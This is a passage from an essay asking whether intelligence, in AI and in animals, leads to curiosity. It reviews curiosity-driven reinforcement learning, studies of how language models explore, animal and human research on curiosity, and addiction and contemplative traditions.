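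Hanson makes a related complaint about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, saying that their argument proves too much because it would apply equally to our own descendants, whose values will also change in ways we can't predict. He doubts that joy is as rare among possible minds as they assume. A commenter on his post answered that most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and that well-informed changes to a car's design may keep the engine running where random ones would not. Our descendants would at least inherit human boredom, and their parents could notice if they started repeating one activity forever.

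## What have artificial agents built to be curious done?

Schmidhuber's designs of 1990 and 1991 were the first in a long line of programs that earn reward for exploring as well as, or instead of, succeeding at a task. These programs come closest to testing how an agent behaves when curiosity is almost its only motive. Their behaviour depended heavily on how their designers measured curiosity. Some found their way through worlds that other programs had failed to get through, while others settled into a loop, which curiosity is supposed to prevent.

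### Paying an agent for its mistakes

The simplest signal rewards prediction error. The agent learns a model that predicts what it will see after each action, and it earns more when the model thought the outcome unlikely:

curiosity reward = −log₂(probability the model gave to what the agent saw next)

The reward is 0 for an outcome the model predicted with certainty, 1 for an outcome it predicted with a probability of one half, and about 10 for an outcome it predicted with a probability of one in a thousand. In practice, engineers often use the squared difference between the predicted and the actual next screen as the reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) used a prediction-error reward to get a program well into the first level of Super Mario Bros without any reward from the game.

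Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried such rewards in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They left the score out of the reward. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can score well in some games just by learning to stay alive. The best version still collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros, with 2,048 copies of the game running at once, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

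Agents built to be curious have learned to play games as a side effect. In Breakout, where a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, every missing brick makes the pattern harder to predict. Losing the last life restores a full wall that the agent has seen many times, so it learned to stay alive and keep hitting bricks. When one agent controlled both paddles in Pong, its rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, the agent also tried to prolong the game rather than win it when it played against the computer. In Bowling, the curious agent outplayed agents trained on the score, apparently because it sought the unpredictable flashing of the scoreboard after a strike.

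Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers put new things along the route to victory. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. These results show that curiosity alone can produce a lot of competence, but in worlds that people had built to reward it. The Pong agent's endless rallies also count against the hope that curiosity leads to variety, since most people would find them dull.

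### The noisy television

Agents that seek surprise are drawn to static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room furthest from the start. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With a curiosity reward added, the agent usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough training.

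Greater intelligence would not fix this. Burda and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect model would still earn reward from true randomness. A more intelligent agent that wanted this reward for its own sake would be better at finding the richest source of noise, and a superintelligence could build one. If it did so on a large enough scale, it would fill the universe with noise.

Some early remedies solved only part of the problem. One was to have the agent predict only what its own actions could affect, so that it would ignore a television playing in the corner. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this failed once researchers gave the agent a remote control, because its actions could then affect the noise.

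Schmidhuber's remedy, which he later developed into compression progress, was to reward improvement:

learning-progress reward = old model's error on an observation − new model's error on the same observation

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how much the choice of curiosity signal matters. Its agents moved around a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares showed learnable patterns of 200 dots, and the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured each agent's prediction error on the learnable half. Guessing "half on" for every dot would give an error of about 7.07. Schmidhuber published two of the signals in 1991. One left the agent with an error of 7.11, meaning it had learned practically nothing, while the other reduced the error to 2.94.

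### Paying for the unfamiliar

Measures of learning progress are costly to compute in large worlds, so many engineers have rewarded rarity instead:

rarity reward = 1/n, or 1/√n, where n is how often the agent has visited this state

This reward shrinks with every visit but never reaches zero. Suppose an agent with no other reward lives in a building with ten rooms. The room it has visited least always gives the largest reward, so the agent will end up visiting all ten in turn, forever, repeating the same pattern even though it never stays in one place.

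Counting also breaks down in most video games, because the same screen hardly ever appears twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way round this. They took a neural network with random settings, which turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers, and froze it. A second network learns to copy its output on the screens that the agent has seen:

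unfamiliarity reward = (second network's output − frozen network's output)²

The copy matches the frozen network's output well on familiar screens and poorly on new ones. The frozen network always produces the same output for the same screen, unlike a coin toss. The table shows average final scores in four Atari games where points are rare.

| Rewarded for | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Pitfall! |
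|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Score and prediction error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
| Score and unfamiliarity | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
| (Average human player) | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents rewarded for prediction error did worse than agents with no curiosity reward, because the researchers had unintentionally created a version of the noisy television problem. To stop agents from memorising the game, they had made it sometimes repeat an agent's last action instead of carrying out its new one. An agent next to a doorway therefore couldn't predict which room it would be in a moment later, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

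Rewarding unfamiliarity led the agent to explore far more. Even without a score, it regularly found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level. But once it had collected all the points it could get reliably, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull, or step on and off a disappearing bridge. Burda and colleagues suspect that dangerous moments stayed unfamiliar because they were hard to reach and survive. Forbes and colleagues class this "dancing with skulls" as a version of the noisy-TV problem.

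The agent also explored only in the short term. To finish the level, a player must get through two locked doors at the end. The level has six locked doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player has to pass up two easier doors to save keys. A person could work this out by counting the keys, but the agent stumbled on the plan only rarely, and the unfamiliarity reward for holding back was too small to encourage it.

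### Information instead of surprise

The fourth signal pays for what the agent learns about how the world works:

information reward = uncertainty about the world before an observation − uncertainty after it

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, estimate this reward with a group of models that have each learned from a different part of the agent's experience. Where the models contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the agent has something to learn. If they all predict a 50:50 chance, they agree, and going to look would teach the agent nothing. In symbols:

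expected information = uncertainty of the averaged prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

The invented cases below show how this differs from rewarding surprise. In each, the agent considers two models equally likely to be right. All amounts are in bits.

| What the agent could observe | Model A | Model B | Expected surprise | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | Certainly blank | Certainly blank | 0 | 0 |
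| A fair coin toss | 50% heads | 50% heads | 1 | 0 |
| A closed box | Certainly empty | Certainly full | 1 | 1 |
| A toss of a loaded coin | 90% heads | 10% heads | 1 | 0.53 |

An agent that seeks surprise is indifferent between the box, the loaded coin and the fair coin. An agent that seeks information opens the box first, then tosses the loaded coin until it knows which way the coin is loaded, and never tosses the fair one.

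Comparing models also lets an agent plan its exploration, because it can work out in advance where the models disagree and go straight there. An agent with a rarity reward has to come across something new by accident before the reward draws it back, and the reward then has to wear off. In a U-shaped maze, Shyam and colleagues' simulated ant reached the far end within 40 attempts, by which point agents using older kinds of reward were only about halfway.

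Theorists have asked what would happen if such an agent had no limits on its reasoning. Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent reasons like AIXI, but instead of reward it seeks observations to which it had assigned a low probability. This works perfectly in a world without randomness, where every surprise gives the agent new knowledge, but the agent gets stuck when the world contains randomness. An online demonstration, *Monte Carlo AIXI*, runs a small approximation of the agent on a grid where one flashing tile shows random signals. The agent gets "hooked on noise" and stops exploring.

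Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by having the agent seek information, as defined by the formula above. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, learns to predict even the results of actions it never takes, and avoids traps it could not escape. In the demonstration, it ignores the flashing tile and explores the rest of the grid.

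Aslanides and colleagues ran approximations of surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents in a ten-by-ten maze containing a dispenser that paid out at random three-quarters of the time. In one version, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. After finding it, the surprise-seekers stayed beside it because its payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. An observer might have thought they were after the reward, but they had no interest in it. The information-seeker had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. In another version, the agents also had to learn the layout and how often the dispenser paid out. There the information-seeker found the dispenser early and moved on. By step 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze and was still revisiting places to improve its estimates.

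These ideal agents are far beyond any real machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that, for a limited lifetime, a program could get arbitrarily close to the best behaviour of either kind if it ran for long enough, but nobody would know how long that was. The comparison is still useful in thinking about superintelligence, because both kinds reason equally well and only their goals determine whether they study their world or stare at one tile. The second goal exists because someone noticed the fault in the first and wrote a new one.

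### Do language models explore unprompted?

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to be useful. Researchers have tested how well they explore without special training to do so, and the results from 2025 were mostly poor. Of the several models tested in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025), only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored better than an agent that acted at random.

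*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared people and language models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to discover up to 720 elements. Only about 1.3% of the possible combinations produce anything. Within 500 attempts, human players found 42 elements on average. Two Llama models found 9 and 25, GPT-4o found 35, and o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, found 177.

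People tended to pick elements that would open up further combinations. "Human", for instance, leads to 83 new elements, but "alien" leads to only one. Most of the models hardly used this strategy and relied on trying elements they had used less often. Pan and colleagues found that the signals inside the larger Llama model that best predicted its choices were in its first layer, but those that tracked how much an element would open up did not peak until layer 72. They concluded that the model had in effect made its choice before it had processed the most useful information. The model that reasoned longest, o1, used the strategy more than people did. Lists of the game's combinations are easy to find online, so some of o1's lead could be memory, though the other models had presumably seen them too.

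Laboratories have long since replaced the models in these tests, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The explanations remain more relevant because they concern what training rewards. According to *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), developers usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, so the agents often don't examine their surroundings. The paper attributes this more to weak incentives to explore than to poor memory. *CoEx* (2025) adds that showing a model examples of successful play biases it towards copying what worked. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5 and still found deficiencies in exploration, but training that took exploration into account improved the agents' performance.

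Even a test designed to measure exploration can penalise an agent for exploring out of interest. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts AI systems into unfamiliar games whose rules and aims they have to discover. *Schema* (2026), which evaluates an agent that tackles such games by writing programs, gives the scoring rule for each level as

level score = (actions a human needed ÷ actions the agent needed)², up to a maximum of 1.15

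An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes three times as many scores 11%. To do well, an agent must learn just enough to win, because any actions it takes to learn more lower its score.

### Training a model to explore

Exploration improves when training rewards its benefits. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) gives a model several attempts at the same task and rewards its performance across all of them, so what it learns from a failed first attempt can help in the next. Its agents explored more and succeeded more often. Value-of-information theory predicts this, because an agent that can try again has a reason to test its options.

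In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on about 8,400 tasks, including twenty questions, Battleship, Wordle and murder mysteries. The model attempted each task many times, and they trained it to prefer the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over one that failed or took much longer. It also got better at kinds of task it had never practised, so it had learned something general about asking good questions.

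In the terms that Amayuelas and colleagues use, the trained model is a better explorer but not a curious one. The training favours whichever attempt gets to the answer soonest, which gives the model no reason to keep asking once it knows who the murderer is. The process that picked its lessons had more in common with Schmidhuber's idea. To decide what to practise next, it estimated

learning potential = spread of the model's scores on a task ÷ its average score

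A task the model always solves has a learning potential of 0, one it solves half the time has 1, and one it solves a tenth of the time has 3. So the method concentrated on tasks the model sometimes solved but hadn't mastered.

These results support the first link in the convergence argument, that capable agents must explore. Better reasoning and more demanding tasks both push systems towards exploring well. The results give much less support to the second link, that agents develop a lasting taste for exploration, because nearly all of this training rewards exploration only when it leads to success. A model could still develop this taste by accident, as animals may have done, but a test that ends with the task would not reveal it.

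### Searching for what is new

Another group of researchers drops the task altogether. In *novelty search*, a program generates many candidate solutions and keeps those that differ most from what it has already produced:

novelty = distance from the most similar earlier result

Burda and colleagues report that this work has repeatedly found that searching for novelty often turns up more interesting solutions than aiming only at the goal. But somebody has to define the distance used to measure novelty. If it compares pixels, a new shade of blue counts as a discovery, as it does in the video games of Yudkowsky's imaginary aliens.

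Language models can better judge which differences matter, because they have learned this from people. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof et al., 2026) describes agents that write a short strategy in words before acting, and explore by varying the strategy instead of the individual clicks. Searching for a setting in an app and looking through the menus lead to different places, whereas two random clicks may both do nothing. These agents beat agents trained with other exploration methods at using apps, calling software tools, coding and controlling simulated bodies, and learned some tasks that had been too hard for the original model. The gain came from the model's judgement about which options were worth trying, which it had learned from human writing. An AI that did not learn from people would need another source for that judgement.

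### Two models left to talk

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the tests it had run on the model. In one test, two copies of Claude talked to each other with no task, and their conversations kept drifting to consciousness, existential questions and spiritual or mystical themes. Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025) quotes the card as calling this "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state", meaning a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the models to do this, and saw it in other Claude models too. A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, reports the pattern in nearly 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4. Its sample transcript ends with "Namaste", emoji of folded hands and descriptions of perfect stillness.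 IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* later described Claude as the first model to show such patterns, which suggests that others have since.

The two copies stop asking questions and end in thanks and silence, even though their conversation can look like one between two minds with a deep interest in the same subject. This may happen because each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt, so a slight shared leaning towards warmth or wonder could grow with every turn. We can't infer anything from this about a superintelligence, which would have goals to pursue and would not depend on a copy of itself for its next thought. But the conversations are evidence against the more modest hope that a system trained on an enormous range of human writing will keep producing variety when nobody asks it for anything in particular.

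## Do animals and people show that intelligence brings curiosity?

Animals are better evidence than any engineered program for the idea that capable minds become curious by themselves, because nobody designed animals to be curious. Curiosity in one species could be an accident of ancestry, so the case would be much stronger if curiosity had evolved separately in distant lineages, as eyes did, and if it increased with intelligence in each.

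### Exploring without a prize

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull taught that all behaviour comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from habits learned while meeting them. Exploration didn't fit his theory. Singh and colleagues recount experiments in which hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window, and Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles for no reward.

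The drive to explore seems to be inborn. Hull's followers could reply that these animals had learned to associate exploring with food, but children start exploring too soon after birth to have learned this. A learned association also fades unless the food keeps coming, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding.

More recent experiments test whether animals want information they can't use. An animal chooses between two options, and about ten seconds later it gets either food or nothing. With one option, a signal immediately shows which it will get, but the animal can't change the outcome. According to *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024), people, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer the option with the signal. Pigeons and starlings choose it even when it gives a fifth as much food. Goldfish learned how the options worked but showed no preference.

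This may not be curiosity. Pigeons show little interest in signals that announce only bad news, so they may simply like the light that announces food. A wild starling that learns early that there is no food can look elsewhere, so a preference for early news would help it. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that the most convincing evidence of human-like curiosity comes from one species, the rhesus macaque. Macaques want information more when the outcome is less certain, and the brain cells that signal the value of food and water also signal the value of information. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* adds that these monkeys, like human infants, pay most attention to moderately surprising things, as Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress would predict.

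The kea, a New Zealand parrot, is famous for its curiosity. Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, taught 17 kea and a group of three-year-old children to push a block into a device that released a reward. In some trials the researchers secretly disconnected the mechanism and delivered the reward themselves. The subjects then had 30 seconds to look inside. Fifteen of the kea looked at least once, a larger share than among the children. But the kea looked just as often when the device had worked normally, whereas the children looked more often when it had failed. The kea were interested in the device, but only the children seemed to want an explanation for its failure.

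Jays, which belong to the crow family, may come closer. Ajuwon and colleagues describe an experiment based on the cups-and-balls magic trick, in which Eurasian jays inspected the cups for longer when the food underneath was not what they had seen go in.

Octopuses are the most distant case, since their ancestors split from ours some 500 million years ago. Jarmoluk and Pelled (2025), in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides*, kept nine octopuses and tried to teach them to unscrew a test tube containing shrimp. Three learned, which gave them a loose cap. After eating, all three let the cap float into the current, caught it, pulled it in and let it go again, more than five times in a row. The other six never had a cap, so the experiment can't show how common this behaviour is. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* explains that it is surprising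 because biologists usually attribute play to a sheltered childhood and a social life to practise for, and octopuses are solitary.

These cases support convergence, because the common ancestor of octopuses and parrots was probably a small worm-like animal that is unlikely to have played. But they don't tie curiosity closely to intelligence. *Curiosity in zebrafish (Danio rerio)?* describes showing zebrafish 30 unfamiliar objects, and reports that researchers have also looked for curiosity in tortoises, honeybees, sheep and penguins. An animal may need very little brain to have some interest in new things.

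### A species' way of life

Closely related species can differ greatly in how much they explore. Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues (2005), in *Exploration of environmental changes relates to lifestyle*, put new objects into the familiar aviaries of ten parrot species. Some live in one area all year, while others are nomads that follow food over long distances. The resident species paid more attention to the changes.

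The researchers then tested the same ten species in unfamiliar places, as described in *Residency and a broad feeding spectrum are related to extensive spatial exploration* (2012). They removed panels on both sides of an aviary, which gave each pair of birds access to two new aviaries with no food in them. For six hours, they followed the first bird to enter. Nomads spent less time exploring than residents and took longer to start touching things with their beaks, although one might expect nomads to be the keener explorers.

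The value of information explains this well. A resident bird may use what it learns about a place for years, whereas a nomad will soon leave, so the same information is worth less to it. Most of the parrots came from families that had lived in captivity for generations, so they hadn't learned these habits by wandering or staying put. Each species seems to have evolved a level of curiosity that balances the benefits of exploring against the drawbacks.

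Wariness of new things also varies with a species' way of life. In 2002 Mettke-Hofmann and two colleagues tested 61 parrot species and found that those that ate many insects were warier of new things, while those that ate leaves were less wary. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, timed how long 1,439 birds of 136 species took to touch familiar food with a strange object beside it. The object delayed migratory birds about two minutes longer than birds that don't migrate. The delay was about a minute shorter for each additional type of food a species ate. This isn't quite a measure of curiosity, since a bird can be unafraid of an object and still have no interest in it.

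Curiosity also varies with circumstances within a species. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* describes two common explanations for why captive animals explore more than wild ones: they have spare time because they needn't search for food or watch for predators, and they have spare energy. A superintelligence might also have its needs met and plenty of time, but this research doesn't show that an agent without a drive to explore would acquire one. Captive monkeys already have that drive, which evolved in the wild, where exploring was often useful. They explore their cages because of it, not because they have worked out that doing so is useful.

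Clever animals may nevertheless suffer more from monotony. Mellor, McDonald Kinkaid and colleagues (2021), in *Nature calls*, surveyed the owners of 1,378 pet parrots from 50 species. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to bite their cage bars, pace the same route or twirl their heads over and over. The researchers infer that intelligent parrots need more mental stimulation. But this is a correlation across species, so other explanations are possible, and species that had invented more new ways of feeding in the wild were no more prone to such behaviour. If the researchers are right, intelligence makes parrots need more variety, and without it they fall into repetitive behaviour.

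### Lineages that gave up their brains

Some animals have lost much of their nervous system after settling into simple lives. A young barnacle swims freely and needs a fairly elaborate nervous system to find a good place to settle. It then fixes itself to a rock for life, and part of this system degenerates. According to *Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida*, the adult of one barnacle species has only about 200 neurons. Tapeworms, mussels and mussels' relatives have also become simpler. Biologists commonly attribute such losses to a monotonous environment and the end of a mobile life.

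*The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* lists only two groups of animals that have completely lost the nervous system, and both are parasites. They are the myxozoans, tiny relatives of jellyfish that live inside other animals, and a group of barnacles that lack a nervous system as adults. The myxozoans' loss may not be complete. *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian* reports five genes of a kind that helps nerve cells receive signals, which raises the possibility of a miniature nervous system that nobody has yet seen.

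Like the cheesecake-maker, the barnacle searches only while something better is worth finding, and once it can no longer move, it loses the neurons it used for searching. This is good evidence against any general tendency of life towards greater curiosity. It is weaker evidence about minds, because natural selection removed the neurons; the barnacle did not value exploration and then decide to give it up. Unlike a barnacle, a curious superintelligence could object to losing its curiosity, and the goal-preservation results suggest that it would.

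### How closely do intelligence and curiosity go together in people?

Psychologists measure a trait called *openness to experience*, which covers interest in ideas, art and new things. In *Personality and Intelligence* (2022), Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined 272 samples totaling 162,636 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between openness and intelligence. A correlation of 0 means that one trait doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.

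If both traits follow a bell curve, we can work out how many of the more intelligent half of the population are also in the more open half:

share = ½ + arcsin(correlation)/π

With a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and openness, the more intelligent of two people would also be the more open one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection. Someone more intelligent than 98% of people would on average be more open than about 66% of them. The link was stronger for the parts of openness that concern intellectual interests. A taste for excitement went with slightly lower scores on tests of acquired knowledge, so a craving for novelty is a poor sign of intelligence.

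The link between intelligence and curiosity looks somewhat closer when researchers measure how much people enjoy thinking and learning. Sophie von Stumm and Phillip Ackerman reviewed 112 studies in 2013 and found that this enjoyment had an average correlation of 0.30 with knowledge and academic performance. At that correlation, if you compare two people, the one who enjoys learning more will also score higher about 60% of the time. But curiosity may well cause some of this, because people who enjoy learning tend to learn more. More curious orangutans are also better at learning to solve problems, and curiosity may be part of the cause there too.

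These figures don't show what would happen at much higher levels of intelligence. Height is a poor predictor of scoring among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall, but it still matters in basketball. Human brains might similarly be too alike for a strong link between intelligence and curiosity to appear. But the figures rule out the argument that clever people are curious, so cleverer machines would be even more curious, because many people have one trait without much of the other.

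Young apes explore more than adults, and juvenile birds generally do too. Anna Giron and colleagues (2023) asked 281 people aged between five and 55 to search a grid of squares for hidden rewards. Children tried more new squares than adults, but adults collected more reward. So the more capable searchers explored less, probably because they could infer more from each square and needed to try fewer.

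Mary Whatley and colleagues (2025) found that older adults described themselves as less curious in general, but that interest in the answers to trivia questions rose after middle age. The researchers suggest that people can follow their own interests once their careers and children demand less attention. If so, retirement would affect people somewhat as captivity affects monkeys, by giving them more spare time while their curiosity remains.

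### Addiction

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let them switch on the current by pressing a lever. Some rats went on to press it thousands of times an hour. Olds also found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, as other rats had done to reach a new place. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for brain stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they starved.

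Greater intelligence doesn't always prevent harmful self-stimulation. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. At times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and she developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Unlike a rat, she understood that this was harming her. She begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

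Gambling machines can have a similar effect without any electrode. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes gamblers in Las Vegas who no longer played to win. They played to stay in what they called the zone, an absorbed state in which time, money and other people disappeared. A large win could annoy them because it interrupted play. A search for new information can't explain their behavior, because they had played the same machine many thousands of times and had nothing left to learn from it.

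The usual reply is that addicts don't endorse their repetitive behavior. The US Centers for Disease Control found that 68% of adult smokers in 2015 wanted to stop, about 55% had tried in the past year, and only about 7% had recently succeeded. If we judge what people value by what they would choose on reflection, most smokers don't value smoking, and addiction is a fault in a mind that values other things.

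The reply is fair as a defence of human values, but it gives much less support to the claim that AIs would produce an interesting future. The future depends on what agents do, whether or not they approve of their own behaviour. A superintelligence could remove a craving that it disowned, but it may have no other desires that would lead it to disown the craving. An AI that wanted only one thing would be like the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's willing addict, who is happy to desire a drug, rather than his unwilling addict, who wants to be free of the desire.

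### Routine

Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that many people are content to keep winning in the same way for years. He said they aren't addicts and would defend their way of life. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether these people ate the same meal every day, or watched the same film every time they went to the cinema. Anyone's life looks repetitive from far enough away. Another reader said that most of them would find a life as static as a repeated video game unbearable.

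Ed O'Brien found in 2019 that people enjoyed repeating an experience, such as watching a film, more than they had expected to, partly because they noticed things they had missed the first time. People who seem content with repetition may therefore still be finding a fair amount of novelty in it. Routine can also leave more room for thinking. Immanuel Kant produced highly original philosophy while keeping so regular a timetable that, according to the poet Heinrich Heine, his neighbours set their clocks by his afternoon walk. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people need novelty mainly at the middle levels of life and can tolerate plenty of repetition in their habits.

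But some people are satisfied with much less variety than others. One reader contrasted people who happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the newest Final Fantasy, a series with long and elaborate stories. He noted that the second group's fun would use up far more resources if each game had to be more complex than the last, and asked whether it would be fair for them to have more than half of the resources. Mario Kart races do differ, since opponents and mistakes vary, but a civilisation of Mario Kart players might still look to Final Fantasy players much like Yudkowsky's imaginary aliens.

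Hanson's point about status seems the most damaging to the convergence claim. If people buy new cars to impress others, they will stop when nobody is left to impress or when new cars no longer impress anyone. Some of the novelty in human life would then depend on rivalry, and a superintelligence that controlled everything would have no rivals. It is unclear how much human novelty-seeking depends on status. Status doesn't seem to explain the behavior of the rats in the maze or the octopuses, since they had no audience.

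### Wanting to stop

The strongest human counterexample is people who have thought hard about their desires and decided that fewer would be better. Buddhism teaches that suffering arises from craving and aims to end craving, including some cravings for knowledge. In one early text, a monk threatens to leave unless the Buddha tells him whether the world is eternal. The Buddha compares him to a man shot with a poisoned arrow who won't let the surgeon remove it until he knows who fired it and what the bow was made of.

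Some Buddhist traditions also describe *nirodha samapatti*, the attainment of cessation, a state in which perception and feeling stop. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues reviewed what is known about it in 2023. Practitioners say they can bring it on deliberately, that it can last up to seven days, and that no outside stimulus can wake them from it. They also report great clarity afterwards.

The laboratory evidence is still thin. Avijit Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) recorded one expert meditator's brain activity during 37 much shorter cessations. One type of brain rhythm began to weaken about 40 seconds before each cessation and was weakest just afterwards. This suggests that something distinctive happens, but the researchers relied on the meditator to say when each cessation had occurred, and a brain recording can't prove that the meditator experienced nothing.

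Christian writers argued about whether the best possible state could become dull. Origen, a third-century theologian, suggested that souls had once contemplated God together and fell away because they became sated. Scholars disagree about how firmly he held this view, partly because his main work on the subject survives mostly in a Latin translation that altered it. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa answered that satiety was impossible because God is infinite and a soul's capacity grows as it learns, so the soul would always make progress and always want more.

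Gregory's heaven fits the idea of convergent curiosity well because he assumes an infinite subject that is worth studying forever. An agent that cares about cheesecake may have no such subject. Origen's souls did get bored, though boredom made them worse off. Other Christians hoped for rest. Thomas Aquinas taught that seeing God would leave nothing more to desire, and he classed some kinds of curiosity as a vice.

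Contemplatives are a harder case than addicts because they endorse how they live. Many of them are highly intelligent, have tried the alternatives and spend decades training themselves to want less. Anyone who says they are mistaken needs a standard for what people should want that doesn't already include curiosity.

The contemplative life does involve a great deal of investigation. Buddhists count the investigation of mental states among the factors that lead to awakening, and the Buddha is said to have taught for 45 years after his awakening. But the investigation was a means of ending craving, and he taught out of compassion. Here again, people explore until they find the answer and then stop looking. Meditators also stop meditating partly because they have to eat, and a mind that didn't depend on a body wouldn't have that reason.

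A better reply is that a contemplative who no longer craves anything has no motive to fill the universe with copies of something, and would probably leave it alone. So contemplatives show that a reflective mind can give up the search for novelty, but they are no evidence that it would want endless repetition for everyone else.

Most people find it hard to go without stimulation, even briefly. In *Just Think* (2014), the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a room for up to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. In one experiment, the room also had a button that gave an electric shock. The participants had already felt the shock, and the analysis covered only those who had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Even so, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man did so 190 times, and the researchers left him out of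 their averages.

This suggests that people are normally restless and that contemplatives have to work against it. Curiosity is only part of the explanation. The participants already knew what the shock felt like, so most weren't pressing the button to find out. Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) isolated curiosity in a different experiment. They gave people trick pens, some of which delivered a shock, and people clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them. Wilson's participants seem mainly to have wanted something to happen. The man who pressed the button 190 times escaped his boredom by doing something extremely repetitive, much like the parrots that bite their cage bars.

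### From evolved minds to trained ones

Octopuses and parrots evolved separately but under similar constraints, so they aren't independent samples of all possible minds. Both have small brains for the problems they face, and their ancestors had to find food in a changing world and died young if they failed. Sorg, Singh and their colleagues found that a built-in drive helps under these conditions. Animals therefore provide good evidence that limited, mobile creatures tend to evolve some kind of curiosity, but very little about a mind that was never short of computation, food or time.

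The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou tries to avoid this difficulty by defining boredom by its function. In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, he describes it as an alarm that alerts an agent to an unsatisfactory situation and pushes it to do something else. He argues, much as Tyler does, that any machine that learns on its own will need this to avoid getting stuck, and even suggests that a confined superintelligence would have to be entertained. But his definition leaves open what the agent finds unsatisfactory, so a paperclip maker might get bored only when production slowed.

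Today's language models have one connection with evolved minds, because they learn from human writing. But that writing includes sutras, prayers and accounts of the zone as well as works of science, and it isn't obvious which of these would most influence a model. The two copies of Claude that ended their conversation in thanks and silence behaved more like the monks than like the curious kea.

The parrots may offer the most practical lesson. An AI that trains on thousands of short, unrelated tasks, starting each one afresh, is rather like a nomadic parrot, because little that it learns in one place will be useful in the next. An AI that worked for years in one changing environment would be more like a resident parrot, and training that rewarded its results over the whole period would give it more reason to investigate things with no immediate use. If the analogy holds, an AI's curiosity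 will depend more on how engineers train it than on how intelligent it is. They could test this by training copies of one model in both ways, then giving each copy free time in an unfamiliar place with nothing to gain there.

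## Would competition among AIs preserve curiosity or remove it?

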